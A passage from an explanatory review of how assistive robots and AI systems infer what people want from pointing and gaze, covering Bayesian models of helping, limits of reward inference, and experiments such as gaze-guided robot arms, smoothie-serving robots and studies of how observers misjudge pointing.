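Their model explains this by assuming that the person pointing wants to help. The guide first predicts what the hunter will do given the hunter's own beliefs, then judges the result using the guide's better knowledge. Jiang and colleagues call this Smithian helping, after Adam Smith's account of empathy, in which we imagine ourselves in another person's situation but keep our own view of it. The value of pointing is the improvement it brings:

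Value of pointing = how well the hunter will do after the point − how well the hunter would have done without it

The guide judges both terms. The more valuable pointing is, the more likely the guide is to do it:

P(point | true situation) ∝ exp(α × value of pointing)

Here α (alpha) plays the same role as β. The hunter then uses Bayes' rule to work out which situation would have made the point worthwhile:

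P(situation | point) ∝ P(point | situation) × P(situation)

Psychologists of language use the same structure, called the rational speech act model, to explain how listeners work out more than a speaker's words literally mean.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the hunter notices a smell that may or may not come from the prey. Pointing it out would raise the hunter's expected score by 40 if it does, but would mislead the hunter and lower the score by 40 if it doesn't. If α is 0.05 and not pointing has a value of 0, the guide points 88 per cent of the time when the smell comes from the prey and 12 per cent of the time when it doesn't. A point therefore multiplies the odds that the smell comes from the prey by about 7.4, although the hunter has smelled nothing new.

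Jiang and colleagues tested the model in a computer game in which a hunter has to shoot a monster hidden in one of three places. The hunter smells a stench 85 per cent of the time near the monster and 15 per cent of the time elsewhere. The guide knows where the monster is but can only choose whether to point at a stench the hunter has already noticed. Hunters who interpreted the pointing as help scored higher on average than hunters who ignored it. They also outscored hunters who treated each point as a second observation of the same stench, so the benefit did not come merely from counting the evidence twice.

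As Jiang and colleagues had predicted, the advantage disappeared when the penalty for moving was very small or very large, because the guide could then make little difference. The evidence for this pattern is weaker, since the test of whether the advantage depended on the penalty was not statistically significant. Both players were computer programs, so the experiment shows that the reasoning works when both sides follow it, but not that people point in this way.

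The guide in this game informs the hunter about the world, but a cook who points at an empty jar may be asking for something. To cover requests, the model would have to treat the cook's goal as part of the unknown situation, and the helper would ask which goal would have made pointing worth the effort.

### Mistaking a glance for a signal

A deliberate signal usually supports a stronger conclusion than an incidental cue because people seldom produce it without a reason. Suppose a cook who wants a new jar of paprika glances at the old one on 60 per cent of occasions, and a cook who does not want one glances at it on 40 per cent. If the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, a glance raises the probability that the cook wants a new jar to 60 per cent. Suppose also that a cook who wants a new jar points at the old one for the housemate on 30 per cent of occasions, and a cook who does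 not want one points on 1 per cent. A point then raises the probability to about 97 per cent. Pointing is much stronger evidence than glancing, even though it is less common among cooks who want a new jar, because cooks who do not want one rarely point.

A system that mistakes a glance for a point will be 97 per cent sure of what the person wants when it should be 60 per cent sure, and it may well order the jar without asking. If it mistakes a point for a glance, it will be 60 per cent sure when it should be 97 per cent sure, so it will ask an unnecessary question or ignore a clear request. The second error is annoying, but usually easier to correct.

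A system can also infer too much from the absence of a signal. With these numbers, there is still about a 41 per cent chance that a cook who does not point wants the jar. If the designers wrongly assume that a cook who wants it will point 95 per cent of the time, the system will estimate that chance at about 5 per cent. This mistake would most harm people who find pointing difficult.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study a related choice between assuming that a person simply pursues their goal (literal) and assuming that they choose actions that will inform the robot (pedagogic). They prove that, when the person and the robot want the same outcome, interpreting behaviour literally is more robust to the robot being wrong about which kind of person it faces, and their experiments with human data support this. This favours treating a glance as incidental unless something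 else, such as eye contact or a raised eyebrow, suggests that the cook meant it to be noticed. But even a literal interpretation assumes that the behaviour serves the goal, which an idle glance may not.

Whether a glance is a signal can also change over time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that in an assistance game, the meaning of an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. A cook who discovers that smart glasses respond to looks may start staring at things to order them, or stop looking at the biscuits. Likelihoods measured before the cook put on the glasses would then be out of date.

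### What behaviour alone cannot settle

All these models assume some link between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this link a planner, a function that turns a reward (what the person wants) into a way of behaving. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they prove that an observer cannot learn both the planner and the reward from behaviour. Even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could explain that behaviour in incompatible ways.

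A cook who always reaches for the paprika may want it and be good at getting it, may want to avoid it and fail every time, or may want nothing and reach out of habit. This ambiguity also appears in the equation for a noisily rational person. If β and every value change sign, the product of β and each value stays the same, and so does every probability.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program's length, and the explanation that the cook wants nothing is also close to the simplest possible. They argue that a sensible account of a real person is more complicated, because it has to specify how forgetful, biased or short-sighted the person is.

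A milder ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines a reward only up to certain adjustments. For example, adding a reward for being at the spice shelf and subtracting a matching amount for the step that leads there would not change the cook's behaviour. The strength of a wish is also hard to separate from how consistently the person acts on it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that someone who is twice as consistent as the learner assumes looks like someone whose rewards are twice as large.

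Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider inferring preferences hopeless. People do it all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest building a few of them into machines. One such assumption is that β is positive, which rules out the perversely incompetent cook.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a more practical approach, collecting behaviour on tasks where researchers already know the reward and learning from those examples how behaviour relates to reward. For gaze, researchers could give volunteers goals and record where they look. This is a good way to estimate the likelihood of a gaze pattern given a goal, provided that people look around the same way when they choose their own goals.

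These replies deal with the strangest explanations, but even an ordinary action can leave it unclear what a person wants now and what they want in the longer term. A cook who takes a biscuit may simply want it, or may want to eat fewer biscuits and have given in to temptation. Both explanations use a positive β and describe a recognisable kind of person, so a helper needs either to make an assumption about how temptation affects the cook or to ask.

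### Wrong models of people

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one encouraging result and one discouraging one. The discouraging result is that, when actions vary continuously, a system can infer a badly wrong reward even if the person differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the system happened to observe.

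The encouraging result sets a limit on the error:

Average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average mismatch between the model and the person

It requires behaviour to respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that even some simple navigation problems don't meet this condition. The number c reflects how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. If a cue hardly depends on what the person wants, as with many glances, c is small and the limit allows large errors.

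Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. They recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and the system had to infer where the pad was. Its estimate improved steadily as its model of the player shifted from near-perfect play towards the way the real players flew. This is reassuring, but it is one game with a single unknown number, and the analysis assumes that enough data would identify the true reward. Hong and colleagues warn that if their condition fails, the inference could be disastrously wrong without anyone knowing.

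*Human irrationality* (2021) compares simulated people with various biases and finds that assuming they are all noisily rational harms inferences about what they want much more than the biases themselves do. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A system that assumes they saw both infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one. A cook who takes the dried chillies at the front of the shelf without noticing the paprika behind them would mislead a helper in the same way.

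Most of these models also assume that the person's way of behaving stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies people who are still learning what they want. Such learning is particularly relevant to gaze, because looking at an option may help form the preference. A cook's first and tenth glances at the paprika may then come from different preferences, but a model that multiplies their likelihoods together treats them as evidence about the same one.

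## Experiments with robots that predict intent from gaze

When a robot arm acts on a wrong guess about someone's goal, such as by reaching for the wrong jar, the person has to wait for it to come back or counter its movement with the joystick. A program can therefore predict goals accurately in most cases without making anyone's task easier. Belardinelli notes that gaze-based systems for shared control have usually concentrated on recognising the intention, or on part of that problem. Only a few experiments have measured whether the help was useful.

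### How gaze enters shared autonomy

A shared-autonomy system first has to match each look to an object. In *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, Aronson and Admoni (2022) built such a system for people steering a robot arm with a joystick. Their software divides the gaze recording into fixations and assigns each to the nearest candidate, which may be a possible goal, a robot joint or an indicator on the screen.

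In *Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, Fuchs and Belardinelli (2021) avoid using fixations because the results depend so much on the choice of threshold. Instead, they treat each gaze sample as a blurred spot with a standard deviation of 2 degrees and calculate how much of the blur falls on each object. They then adjust for the object's visible size, so that nearby looks aren't all attributed to a large object.

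The system next updates its belief over a fixed list of goals. Aronson and Admoni calculate one set of probabilities from gaze and another from the joystick, then multiply them:

P(goal | gaze, joystick) ∝ P(goal | gaze) × P(goal | joystick)

This assumes that the goals start out equally likely, and that gaze and joystick movements are independent once the goal is known. The source with the stronger prediction has more influence on the result, even when that prediction is wrong. Suppose the left cup is 95 per cent likely judging by gaze alone, and the right cup is 80 per cent likely judging by the joystick alone. The combined estimate favours the left cup, at 83 per cent.

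According to Belardinelli, Singh and colleagues (2020) combine gaze with planning and use gaze as a prior. An idle glance causes the same trouble here, because later actions have to outweigh the misleading prior.

Finally, the system has to decide how much to help. One method blends the two sets of commands:

movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The parameter α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Belardinelli describes a proposal by Jain and Argall to set the amount of help by the difference in likelihood between the two most likely goals.

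Aronson and Admoni use a different method, from Javdani and colleagues, that can help before any goal stands out. The robot chooses the movement with the highest average value across all the goals, weighting each goal by its probability:

robot's movement = the action that maximises the sum, over all goals, of P(goal) × value of the action for that goal

The system then adds this movement to the person's command. Suppose an arm starts midway between a paprika jar on the left and a cumin jar on the right, both some way ahead. Moving diagonally towards the wanted jar has a cost of 0, moving straight ahead has a cost of 1, and moving diagonally towards the other jar has a cost of 3. If the jars are equally likely, the average cost is 1 for going straight ahead and 1.5 for either diagonal, so the arm goes straight ahead, which helps whichever jar the person wants.

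Once the probability of paprika passes two-thirds, the method rates the left diagonal as the best option and the arm turns, even though there may still be almost a one-in-three chance that it is heading for the wrong jar. To keep the calculation manageable, the method assumes that all doubt about the goal will disappear at the next step, so it assigns no value to waiting or asking.

### Predicting a sandwich order

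The simplest case of predicting intent from gaze is a person choosing from things laid out on a table. In *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration* (Huang, Andrist and colleagues, 2015), 13 pairs of strangers made toy sandwiches, without a robot. One person, the customer, sat in front of 23 ingredients and asked for 15 of them, one at a time and without pointing. The other person added each ingredient to the sandwich. They then swapped roles. Both wore eye-tracking glasses, and 276 requests had enough gaze data to analyse.

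Random guessing would have identified the next ingredient between 4 and 11 per cent of the time, depending on how many were left. Choosing the last ingredient the customer had looked at was right 65 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on four features of the customer's gaze: the number of glances at each ingredient, the length of the first glance, the total looking time, and whether the ingredient was the last one looked at. The classifier was right 76 per cent of the time, and its correct predictions came about 1.8 seconds before the customer spoke.

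A robot could not use all of those 1.8 seconds. Huang and colleagues measured the lead from the last change in the prediction to the moment the customer spoke, but the last change can only be identified afterwards. The classifier gave the correct ingredient an average probability of only 0.36 at the start of this period and 0.75 by the time the customer spoke, so a robot that waits for a higher probability before acting has less time left.

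The classifier was more accurate when it made a prediction only if some ingredient had a probability above 0.5. This version made no prediction for 29 per cent of requests and was right on 86 per cent of the rest. Judging from these figures, the version that always made a prediction was right on only about half of the requests that this one skipped. Whether those extra predictions are worth making depends on what the robot does with them.

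Huang and colleagues also examined 62 wrong predictions. In 23 of them, the eye tracker recorded no look at the ingredient the customer asked for. The tracker may have missed the look, or the customer may have chosen the ingredient while making an earlier request. A better tracker would fix the first problem. Fixing the second would require the system to remember looks from earlier requests, but it treated each request separately.

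In other cases customers divided their gaze between two or more ingredients, or looked more at one they didn't order. More accurate tracking would not help much, because a customer who is still comparing ham and turkey has not yet formed the preference the classifier is supposed to predict.

Some customers looked at the sandwich-maker, then at an ingredient, then back at the sandwich-maker, as if to check that they had been understood. Huang and colleagues suggest that this pattern may be a deliberate signal. The customer often wanted the ingredient they had looked at this way, but in one of the failed predictions they wanted a different one.

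### A robot that starts moving early

In *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Huang and Mutlu (2016) used the sandwich data to train a robot arm that served fruit smoothies. They analysed orders from 24 people, who each chose five fruits from a menu of 12 and asked for them aloud. Each person ordered one drink from a robot that responded only to speech and another from a robot that also used gaze.

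The gaze-based robot planned a movement when its confidence that the person wanted a particular fruit passed 0.36, and began to move when that confidence passed 0.43. It moved further when it was more confident, but did not grasp a fruit until the person asked for one. The second threshold was not very strict. Wrong predictions in the sandwich data had an average final confidence of 0.43, so some of them must have exceeded it.

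The robot predicted the right fruit 56 per cent of the time, compared with 8 to 12.5 per cent by chance. This is well below the 76 per cent in the sandwich study. When Huang and Mutlu asked people to look at particular fruits and name them, the software matched the gaze to the wrong fruit in about 19 per cent of cases. In 8 of the 53 failed predictions, the person had looked at no fruit before making the request, and in another 18 they had apparently looked only at fruits they didn't request.

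Even so, the robot grasped the requested fruit sooner, on average 6.3 seconds after the request, compared with 8.8 seconds for the robot that waited for speech. It took 5.4 seconds when its prediction was right. Even when its prediction was wrong, it took only 7.4 seconds, partly because the arm was often already close to the right fruit. After a wrong prediction, it set off in the right direction about 0.03 seconds later than the robot that waited.

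Wrong guesses did little harm because the robot did nothing that was hard to undo. It only moved its empty gripper, then waited for the person to say which fruit they wanted. If it had dropped each predicted fruit into the blender, the same accuracy would often have put the wrong fruit in the smoothie.

Eight people said they preferred the gaze-based robot because it seemed efficient or proactive. Two preferred the other robot. One of them found it "freaky" that the gaze-based robot could almost guess what they wanted, and the other disliked seeing it move the wrong way. A third person thought the gaze-based robot had followed their eyes before they had decided. If so, its movement might influence the choice.

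Belardinelli points out that the customers in this experiment only had to look at the menu and choose a fruit, so most of their looks were relevant to the choice. Someone steering a robot also has to look at the robot, obstacles and the place where the object will go.

### Gaze alongside a joystick

Admoni and Srinivasa (2016), in *Predicting user intent through eye gaze for shared autonomy*, proposed adding gaze to the joystick commands that shared-autonomy systems already used. In their scheme, the probability of a goal depends on how close the person's gaze is to it. Belardinelli notes that they presented no experimental data.

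Aronson, AlMutlak and Admoni (2021), in *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, found that gaze predicted people's goals better than their control input did. They used a hidden Markov model, which takes account of the order in which people look at things. Aronson and Admoni later used a similar model trained on recordings from an earlier robot task, and it identified the goal 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

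By the end of a trial, this model gave the correct goal a median probability of 92 per cent but a mean of only 63 per cent. The probability was therefore at least 92 per cent in half of the trials, but in the other half it must have averaged about 34 per cent or less, which is roughly chance.

Aronson and Admoni also worked out when gaze should help. A joystick often reveals the goal just when the robot needs to know it. If two cups are both straight ahead, a person pushes the stick forward for either, and the robot can help without knowing which one they want. When the paths divide, the person pushes left or right. For a noisily rational person with n possible actions, they prove that once mistakes are costly enough:

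expected loss ≤ Rmax ÷ (1 + exp(Rmin) ÷ (n − 1))

Here Rmin is the loss from the smallest mistake and Rmax is the loss from the largest. With three possible actions and both losses at 5, the limit is about 0.07. If both losses rise to 10, it falls below 0.001. The expected loss is smaller when mistakes are worse because the person becomes so much more likely to make the best movement, and the robot can learn from that movement.

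This reasoning fails if the controls prevent people from making the best movement. A joystick that moves in two directions can't steer a robot hand in all six of its dimensions at once, so the user has to switch between modes. While the user pushes the hand forward, the robot could also move it sideways. The joystick input doesn't yet show which side the user wants, but an early glance at one of the cups might.

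Aronson and Admoni tested this with 12 people who controlled a laboratory robot from home. They had to grasp one of two cups, so a random guess had a 50 per cent chance of being right. The robot started midway between the cups, and the handles faced different ways, so the robot had to move and turn differently for each. Each person did four trials with help based on the joystick, four with help based on gaze and four with both.

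Overall, adding gaze to the joystick did not improve how long people took or how much they had to use the stick. In 21 of the 47 combined trials, gaze gave a prediction within about 20 seconds. These trials were shorter than those with joystick-based help and required less steering. But people were not randomly assigned to look early, so these trials might have been quick anyway, since a person may look at the right cup early when a trial is going well.

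The arm's movements are better evidence that the early looks helped. When the robot predicted the goal early from gaze, it moved sideways sooner, but its forward movement was about the same as in the other trials. The theory predicts this because only the sideways movement depended on the goal.

People took longer when the robot's help relied on gaze alone than with either of the other kinds of help. In 33 of 95 trials, they never fixated on either cup, perhaps because they remembered where the cups were or could see them from the corner of their eye. In those trials, the robot could help only with the part of the movement that was the same for both cups.

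Wrong predictions were worse than no predictions. The estimate from gaze usually stayed at 50 per cent until the first fixation on a cup, then jumped close to 100 per cent. If that fixation was a stray glance or a tracking error, the robot headed for the wrong cup. The person then looked at that cup to avoid hitting it, and the system counted each look as further evidence that they wanted it. One participant compared the experience to holding "a slimy eel", and some people gave up and changed their goal to suit the robot.

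The model made this confident error because its possible explanations for looking at a cup included that it was the goal, but not that it was in the way. Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze for the first prediction and then ignoring it once the joystick input becomes informative. The person could then correct the robot's course, although it might already have gone some way in the wrong direction.

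Most of the looks in this experiment seem to have been incidental cues, since eight of the 12 people did not notice that any version of the robot responded to their eyes. Deliberate looking has worked better in at least one system. Belardinelli describes an experiment by Webb and colleagues in which operators looked at a target and pressed a button to confirm it. They needed fewer attempts to grasp the object and finished faster than with a joystick alone. The button removed most of the doubt about what the look meant, but with it the robot no longer had to infer the goal from natural gaze.

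### High scores without any help

Fuchs and Belardinelli obtained much higher prediction scores, but their robot did not yet help anyone. During the pandemic they could recruit only four people, all of whom worked on the project, including Fuchs and Belardinelli. Each person used a hand-held controller to move a simulated gripper, pick up one of three cylinders and put it in one of three places. The system had to distinguish six intentions, so chance accuracy was 16.7 per cent.

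The system was right 78 per cent of the time when the cylinders stood in a line and 75 per cent when they stood in a triangle, although it had trained only on the line. These figures cover only the moments when the system was confident enough to make a prediction, which was a little over three-quarters of the time. A second version learned one general pattern for picking up and one for putting down, rather than a separate pattern for each position. Its accuracy was 88 per cent for the line and about 90 per cent for the triangle.

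The task was easier than choosing among six options, because the system also received the state of the grasp button. This largely revealed whether the person was picking something up or putting it down, which left three options. For putting down, a coloured disc marked the correct place and the other two places were invisible, so people had no reason to look at them. The successful transfer from the line to the triangle is still encouraging, because it suggests that a model can learn how people look at a target without learning where every target is.

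Razin and Feigh (2017) reported a higher score still in *Learning to Predict Intent from Gaze During Robotic Hand-Eye Coordination*, a paper from the AI conference AAAI. Seven people used levers in a modified arcade game to pick up an object with a claw, hold it in position and drop it down a chute. Two of the eight classifiers tested passed 94 per cent accuracy with their best set of features, and the better of the two reached 97 per cent. But adding gaze to data about the claw's movement did not improve predictions, even when the researchers shifted the data to allow for the eyes moving ahead of the claw.

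The classifiers labelled each moment as "move", "hold" or "ready" (the last 210 milliseconds before a movement), but did not identify which object the person wanted. Razin and Feigh derived these labels from the motion of the claw, which gave data about that motion an advantage. Chance accuracy would be 33 per cent if the three labels were equally common, but 77 per cent of the samples were "move", so a program that always answered "move" would have been right that often.

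Gaze alone looks much weaker against that standard. Predictions from eye position and speed were about 75 to 85 per cent accurate, but they scored only 0.63 on a measure that allows for some labels being more common than others. On that measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions from the claw's movement scored 0.82.

Razin and Feigh suggest that gaze added little because people spent most of their time following the moving claw with their eyes. Their tracker also took only 30 readings a second and probably missed many quick eye movements. These results are compatible with the finding by Aronson and colleagues that gaze predicts goals better than control input. The claw's speed shows whether it is moving, while a look at one of several objects may show where the person wants it to go.

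### Giving gaze to foundation models

The systems described so far learned from recordings of similar tasks or used rules written for the task. In *Intent at a Glance*, Tay, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe GAMMA, a system that interprets gaze using a foundation model, which is a large model trained on very broad data and usable for many tasks. They did not train the model on the specific tasks they used it for.

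The user wears smart glasses and looks at each relevant object for at least two seconds. GAMMA marks where the user looked with numbered dots on an image from the robot's camera and gives the image to a multimodal model. The model first identifies the objects near the dots, then infers what the user probably wants done with them. Looking at a coffee pod and then at a coffee machine, for example, suggests putting the pod in the machine. The robot may have to handle the objects in a different order from the one in which the user looked at them. If someone looks at a glass of milk and then at a closed microwave, the robot has to open the microwave first.

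Tay and colleagues tested five models on still images. In 30 laboratory tabletop scenes, the best model inferred the intended task 94 per cent of the time, choosing from limited sets of objects and actions. In 45 more varied scenes, where the models chose from 10 descriptions, the best score was 73 per cent, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The researchers drew the descriptions at random, so some of the wrong ones were probably easy to rule out. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

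Six students then used GAMMA for four tasks with a real robot arm, such as moving a plant from under a lamp. They also did the tasks with a panel of virtual buttons, each of which moved or turned the arm in one direction for as long as they looked at it. GAMMA took less than half as much of their time as the buttons did, and they found it less demanding and less frustrating.

Four of the six nevertheless preferred the panel. They said it gave them more direct control, felt more interactive or was more consistent. They also rated their own performance higher with the panel, because they could correct mistakes as they went. GAMMA often needed a second attempt, mainly because it chose unreliable grasps. In a separate test on images, the model that chose grasps in the user study picked a suitable one only 60 per cent of the time.

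So a robot can infer the right goal and still be a poor helper if the person can't step in when it fumbles. The preference for control might differ among people who find it tiring to operate a panel with their eyes. All six students were healthy, and Tay and colleagues cite earlier work in which users without major mobility impairments were especially likely to want control.

GAMMA also relies on deliberate looking. Before teaching the students how to use it, Tay and colleagues asked them to convey what they wanted through natural gaze, and the system's method could interpret the gaze of five of the six. The sixth also looked at the robot. But the five knew they were supposed to communicate with their eyes, so the result is weak evidence about glances people make without meaning to ask for anything.

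Gaze can also improve a robot without telling it anything about its user. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, work with models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. During training, they reward a model for attending to the parts of an image where a person would probably look:

training loss = error in the robot's actions + λ × mismatch between human gaze and the model's attention

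The "human" gaze comes from another program that predicts where people look. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the mismatch matters. Average success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 82.0 to 90.8 per cent with a small λ, but fell to 41.6 per cent with a very large one, presumably because copying gaze then mattered more than doing the task. On a real robot, success at placing a cube on a plate rose from 32 to 44 per cent, and at putting a cup in a container from 64 to 72 per cent.

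These gains are in how well the robot carries out instructions. The finished robot does not track anyone's eyes, and the person states the task in words, so the robot does not have to guess the goal and there is no chance level to compare it with. The results support the idea that human gaze marks useful parts of a scene, but not that it reveals an unstated goal.

### Why a short list makes the problem easier

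The scores from these experiments are hard to compare because the systems were choosing between very different things.

| Experiment | People | Options | Chance | Correct predictions | Effect of help on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 13 pairs | 9 to 23 ingredients | 4–11% | 76% | Not tested |
| Huang and Mutlu | 24 | 8 to 12 fruits | 8–12.5% | 56% | Fruit grasped 2.5 seconds sooner |
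| Aronson and Admoni | 12 | 2 cups | 50% | Early prediction in 21 of 47 combined trials | No overall gain from adding gaze |
| Fuchs and Belardinelli | 4 | 6 actions | 16.7% | 75–90% | Not tested |
| Razin and Feigh | 7 | 3 movement states | 33%, or 77% by always answering "move" | Up to 97%, without a gain from adding gaze | Not tested |
| Tay and colleagues | 6 in the robot study | 10 descriptions in the varied scenes | 10% | 73% in those scenes | Faster than the panel, but 4 of 6 preferred the panel |

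In the smoothie experiment, the researchers settled almost everything in advance. The customer always wanted one of the fruits on the menu, wanted the robot to fetch it and was about to say so. The system only had to work out which of at most 12 fruits it was.

If a camera ran all day in a kitchen, not every look over the ingredients would lead to a request. If only one in ten did, the sandwich classifier would correctly predict a request in only 7.6 per cent of cases, even if it kept its 76 per cent accuracy on real requests.

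The list of possibilities also grows quickly when the action is unknown. If the robot only has to work out which of 12 objects to fetch, there are 12 possible answers. If the person might want any of five actions that involve one object and then another, such as pouring the first into the second, there are 12 × 11 × 5 = 660. A foundation model can dismiss most of these as implausible, such as pouring a plate into a lamp. But the same common sense will make it more likely to misread someone with an unusual wish, such as a person who looks at the coffee pod and the machine because they want the pod kept away from it.

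Another advantage of physical objects is that a wrong guess can still be useful if it's near the right object. A robot that reaches for the mango when the customer wants the papaya beside it has already covered most of the distance. A wrong guess about someone's goal usually doesn't help in this way. If a cook wants a substitute for paprika, a robot that has ordered more paprika is no closer to finding one.

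Some goals don't correspond to any object a person can look at. A cook who wants dinner ready by seven may glance at the clock, the oven and the half-chopped onions. A system could match each glance to the right object without inferring that the cook wants dinner ready by seven.

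## Experiments on which object a pointing gesture picks out

A pointing finger is usually better evidence of what someone has in mind than a stray glance, but it can be hard to tell exactly where the finger is pointing. When the object is a few metres away, even a careful observer may pick the wrong one, and a robot can make the same mistake for the same reason.

### Why people misjudge where others are pointing

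In *Spatial (Mis-)Interpretation of Pointing Gestures to Distal Referents*, Herbort and Kunde (2015) tested 64 students as both observers and pointers. As observers, the students saw a computer-generated man pointing at a vertical pole 1, 2 or 3 metres away and clicked on the spot they thought he meant. As pointers, they pointed at numbered squares on a real pole while sensors recorded the positions of the eye, shoulder, arm and fingertip.

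When the students pointed, they put the fingertip on the line between the eye and the target, but when they judged where the man was pointing, they extended the line of his arm and finger. They almost ignored his head, although another group could tell from similar pictures where he was looking. Raising his arm by 10 degrees moved their answers up by about 35 centimetres at a distance of 3 metres, but tilting his head by 10 degrees moved them by less than 1 centimetre.

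The two lines cross at the fingertip and then move apart. Let h be the height of the eyes above the shoulder, r the horizontal distance from the shoulder to the fingertip, and D the horizontal distance from the shoulder to the target. An observer who extends the arm perfectly will guess too high by:

error = h × (D − r) ÷ r

If a cook's eyes are 21 centimetres above the shoulder and the fingertip is 70 centimetres in front of it, the error grows by 3 centimetres for every 10 centimetres beyond the fingertip.

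| Distance to the target | How far the arm line passes above it |
|---|---|
| 70 cm (touching it) | 0 cm |
| 1 m | 9 cm |
| 2 m | 39 cm |
| 3 m | 69 cm |

At 2 metres, an observer could easily pick a jar on the shelf above the one the cook means.

Real observers' guesses drift from the line towards the height of the pointer's shoulder as the distance grows. Herbort and Kunde explain this with a Bayesian model, in which the direction of the arm becomes less reliable with distance, so the observer relies more on a prior belief that targets tend to be near shoulder height. On average, the prior had about 6 per cent of the weight at 1 metre and 35 per cent at 3 metres. If the cook points at a jar at eye level 3 metres away, the drift reduces the error from 69 to about 38 centimetres.

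Herbort and Kunde also tested six pairs of people in the same room. The observers guessed too high at every distance, and the error was larger when the pole was further away. Bangerter and Oppenheimer (2006), in *Accuracy in detecting referents of pointing gestures unaccompanied by language*, note that claims of low accuracy conflict with research showing that people detect the direction of gaze very accurately. What counts as accurate depends partly on the task. At a distance of 3 metres, an error of 3 degrees is about 16 centimetres, which matters much more for finding a jar than for finding a car.

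Telling people about the mistake only partly corrects it. Herbort and Kunde (2016), in *How to point and to interpret pointing gestures*, gave some observers a diagram of the eye–finger line and told them to ignore the arm. Their errors were about 25 per cent smaller than those of observers without this advice. Seven of the 12 informed observers later mentioned using the eye–finger line, and even they guessed almost 12 centimetres too high on average. In a second experiment, pointers looked at the target, closed their eyes and then pointed. This cut the error by almost half, presumably because the pointers could no longer line up the fingertip by sight.

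The mismatch seems to come mainly from differences in viewpoint. Herbort, Krause and Kunde (2020), in *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures*, used virtual reality to separate a person's role from their viewpoint. Each of 24 women both pointed and interpreted pointing, sometimes from the pointer's viewpoint and sometimes from 3.5 metres to the side. Viewpoint had a much larger effect than role. When participants saw the scene from the pointer's viewpoint, they followed the eye–finger line whether they were pointing or interpreting.

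In *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space*, Krause and Herbort (2024) report that observers combine what they see behind the fingertip with the direction of the arm. They rely more on what is behind the fingertip when they stand close to the pointer, and more on the arm's direction when they watch from the side. Observers also have individual biases, so the same gesture can consistently seem to point higher or further right to one person than to another.

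Herbort and Kunde conclude that robots need two models of pointing. A robot that interprets a person's gesture should use the line people follow when they point. A robot that points something out to a person should aim its arm according to how observers interpret pointing, even if the gesture looks slightly unnatural.

### Teaching machines which line to follow

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Embodied Reference with Touch-Line Transformer*, tested whether the eye–fingertip line also helps a machine. Their system receives a photograph of someone pointing and a sentence such as "the knife on the table", and has to draw a box around the object. During training, it receives a penalty if the object it chooses lies further from the direction of the eye–fingertip line than the correct one does:

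penalty = the larger of 0 and (cos a − cos b)

Here *a* is the angle between the eye–fingertip line and the line from the eye to the correct object, and *b* is the same angle for the chosen object. Li and colleagues also trained one version that used the line from elbow to wrist and another on photographs from which they had erased the person.

A box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the true one. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

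| Version | Correct with at least 25% overlap | Correct with at least 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 54.7% | 14.0% |
| Person erased | 59.1% | 32.4% |
| Person visible, no line | 64.9% | 37.2% |
| Elbow–wrist line | 69.5% | 35.5% |
| Eye–fingertip line | 71.1% | 39.0% |
| Human volunteers | 94.2% | 53.3% |

The eye–fingertip line did better than the other line, but by less than 2 percentage points on the easier measure. Even the version tested without the person visible beat the best earlier system, which used images that included the person. On the stricter measure, that version accounts for 18.4 of the 25 points gained over the earlier system, so most of the improvement there came from a better model of images and sentences. On the easier measure, it accounts for only 4.4 of the 16.4 points gained, and the rest came when the person was visible. *A Multimodal Depth-Aware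 Method for Embodied Reference Understanding* (2025) reports that most systems for this task still rely mainly on the text and perform poorly when the scene is cluttered or ambiguous.

The eye–fingertip line doesn't always work either. *AD-DINO* (2024) reports that people pointing at something nearby adjust their arm to the space available, so neither this line nor the arm line is reliable. At longer range, the gesture may not single out one object at all. *Pointing and reference reconsidered* precisely tracked people's movements in object-identification games to test the theory that a point directly picks out its referent, and found that the theory fails especially for distant objects.

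Müller, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing-Guided Target Estimation via Transformer-Based Attention*, trained a neural network to estimate which object a person is pointing at from the relation between the hand and the objects. They used a camera in a robot's eye to film 18 people pointing at ten objects on a table. Software located 21 points on each hand and the centre of each object, and calculated the angle between the index finger and the direction to each object. The network then gave a score to each object and to the possibility that the person wasn't pointing.

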